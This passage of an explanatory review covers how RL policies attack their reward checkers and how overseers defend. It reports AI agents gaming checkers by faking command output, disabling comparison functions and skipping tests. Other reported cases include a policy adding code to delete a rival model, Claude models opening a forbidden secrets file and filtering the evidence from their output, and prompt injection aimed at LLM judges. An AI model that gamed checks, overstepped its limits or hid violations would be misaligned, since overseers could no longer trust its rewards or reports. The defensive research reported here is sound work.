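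An attacker may not need access to the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could change a model for everyone by writing prompts and voting answers up or down. The user planted false facts, insecure coding patterns and fake financial news this way.

None of these studies compares a harmful reward function with poisoned labels under matched conditions. Someone who writes a reward function has more control than a malicious rater, because the code scores every answer, while the rater usually supplies only a few of the labels.

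### Programs that interfere with their checker

A test suite has to run whatever code the policy writes, so that code can harm the machine. Zhang and colleagues trained eight small models on coding problems, using prompts that gave them a motive to misbehave. In one prompt, another team's new model would make a developer's achievements worthless. The policy solved the coding problem and added a command to delete the new model.

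When the prompts contained only such background information, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced harmful code in 74.4 per cent of training runs, and the three reasoning models did so in 3 to 28 per cent. A run counted if harmful code appeared even once, and Zhang and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke it, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary training.

A strict sandbox would protect the other team's model, but a program inside the sandbox can still slow or crash training by using too much time or memory. Sandboxes can also fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

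The policy's code can also interfere with the score. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires an agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. One exploit replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected text.

Adding the tests only after the agent has finished stops it from editing them, but the replaced command would still be there when the tests ran. Running the checker in a fresh sandbox removes that problem, because the system copies in only the requested outputs. For duplicate removal, that would be a single Python file.

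Choosing what to copy is harder for larger tasks. In one such task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The system at first copied the whole project folder, including any tests the agent had altered. Even a single copied file can contain code that interferes with the tests when they run it.

Zeng and colleagues therefore added an attack-and-repair loop. A language model reads the checker's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a model repairs the checker or changes the list of files to copy. The system accepts the repair only if a review finds that the task's requirements are intact, known honest solutions still pass, and a model that has not seen the checker can still solve the task.

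On the Astropy task, the first repair limited the copy to one file. The attacker then disabled the function that compares results. The next repair supplied a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote it. Later attacks involved making up answers for the tested cases, skipping tests or ending the program early, and each led to another repair.

The aim was for a weaker model to prepare checkers for stronger ones. GPT-5.6-Luna ran the loop on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, and three stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt:

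| Checker | Attack without hints | Attack with published tricks | Attack after reading the checker | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate workspace | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate workspace and repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation stopped most attacks that used published tricks but hardly any by an attacker who could read the checker. Repairs helped against both, although an attacker who could read the checker still succeeded in nearly two-thirds of attempts. The defence is therefore much stronger if the overseer can keep the checker's code secret. On a set of tasks that required fast code for graphics processors, Opus 5 never beat the repaired checkers without hints but beat them in 81.1 per cent of attempts after reading the checkers.

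Without the conditions for accepting a repair, informed attacks succeeded slightly less often, at 57.5 per cent, but honest attempts succeeded only 71.2 per cent of the time because the repairs had begun to reject correct work.

Zeng and colleagues included only tasks that Luna could solve, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker model can protect tasks beyond its own ability. They also tested the repaired checkers only against finished models, not against a policy in training, which would make many more attempts.

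### Records the policy cannot write

A checker that looks only at the final result cannot enforce rules about how the agent reached it. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must replace a leaked access key without opening a file of other services' secrets. The services end up in the same state whether or not the agent opens the file. The agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence because the agent is the one being checked.

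In Ghosh's design, a program outside the agent's reach records each command and digitally signs the record before the command takes effect. It also signs a report from the operating system whenever something opens the forbidden file. After the agent finishes, a checker with no network access calculates the reward from the signed record and the final state of the services. Changing the record afterwards invalidates the signature, and anyone who has the record can recalculate the reward.

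Three Claude models opened the forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, usually by searching every file in the project for remaining copies of the leaked key. Some filtered the secrets out of the search results, so a judge reading the transcript might have seen only a careful final check. When Ghosh repeated the rule in the instructions for that step and explained that searching a file counts as opening it, none of another 24 attempts broke the rule.

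Before releasing each checker, Ghosh also tests that it gives honest solutions a 1 and scripted cheats a 0. The released tasks come with four different honest solutions and 40 different cheats. Most of the cheats do the whole job properly and add one violation, so the violation must be what causes the zero. One cheat hid the new key by writing it backwards in a script and originally earned the full reward. Ghosh corrected the checker and kept the cheat as a permanent test.

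Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that earned a reward in 127 attempts at eight tasks, only one of which is public. This is evidence of how a model ordinarily behaves, and Ghosh acknowledges that a policy trained against the checkers might find new flaws in them. Ghosh's company offers further tasks under a commercial licence, so it has a financial interest in the method.

### Answers that influence the judge

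A language model that judges a program reads its comments, which a Python interpreter skips. If a comment claims that an expert has already approved the code and that it deserves full marks, the model may follow the comment instead of the rubric. Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning that text the model should only assess acts as an instruction.

The policy can discover prompt injection during training, without an outside attacker. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports adversarial outputs of this kind in preliminary experiments and adds rules against them to the judge's instructions. Such rules work only if the judge reliably follows them over any instructions in the text it is judging. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* also describes attacks that contain no instructions and change the verdict through small alterations to the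 text.

A program can limit the damage by controlling what happens to the judge's score. OpenAI's service restricts the score to a set range and converts anything that is not a number to 0. An injected instruction can still produce the highest permitted score, but nothing above it. OpenAI also advises customers to compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, because a policy that exploits the judge will get high scores from the judge and low ones from the experts. These are design choices and advice, and their effect on prompt injection has not been measured.

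Removing comments before the judge sees the code would block the example above. But it would also remove useful comments, and the policy could put the same claim in a variable name or a printed message. When a program can check a criterion exactly, the overseer can avoid the problem by using the program instead of the judge.

### Restricted languages and proof-carrying code

No method can determine, for every Python program, whether it will finish. A service that accepts Python therefore has to stop programs that run too long and rely on a sandbox to block unwanted actions. A restricted language avoids these problems by leaving out the features that cause them.

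OpenAI's service includes a small example. Customers can combine the scores of several graders in a formula that uses five arithmetic operators and eight functions, such as the minimum and the square root. For the question about sodium bicarbonate, the formula might be

safe × (accuracy + clarity) / 2

where "safe" is 1 for an acceptable dose and 0 for a dangerous one. A dangerous answer then scores zero. The formula has no loops and no way to open a file, so it always finishes and changes nothing on the machine. But it also can't go through a list to check the order of the elements. Another grader has to do that and pass on the result.

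Cedar is a language that Amazon developed for writing access rules. Each rule permits or forbids an action depending on who wants to do it, what it affects and the circumstances. Cedar has no loops and can't use files or the network, so every decision finishes. Its simplicity also lets a solver prove facts about a set of rules, for example that a new version permits nothing the old one prohibited.

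A Cedar rule could forbid the agent in Ghosh's task from opening the secrets file. It could not by itself require the agent to update every service before cancelling the old key, because Cedar decides on each action separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. Another program would have to track the updates and supply that information to Cedar.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, allows a more general language but requires more of the author, who must supply a program and a proof that it obeys certain rules, such as staying within its own memory or finishing within a fixed number of steps. The recipient checks the proof before running the program. This check is mechanical even when the proof was difficult to find, and the recipient doesn't need to trust the author or the tool that found the proof.

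A drawback of proof-carrying code is that the recipient must reject a safe program if its author cannot prove that it is safe. Language models like those that Ma and colleagues trained to write verified programs may make such rejections less common, although their proofs concerned what short programs compute, not whether reward code is safe to run. Cedar and proof-carrying code were both designed for other purposes, and their use as defences against unsafe reward code is a proposal whose effectiveness has not been measured.

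Restricting the checker's language also does not restrict the policy's program, which still needs a sandbox if the checker runs it. A guarantee about termination and side effects does not control which answers the score rewards. A reward function that favours harmful answers could satisfy all of these rules, since it can finish quickly and leave every file unchanged.
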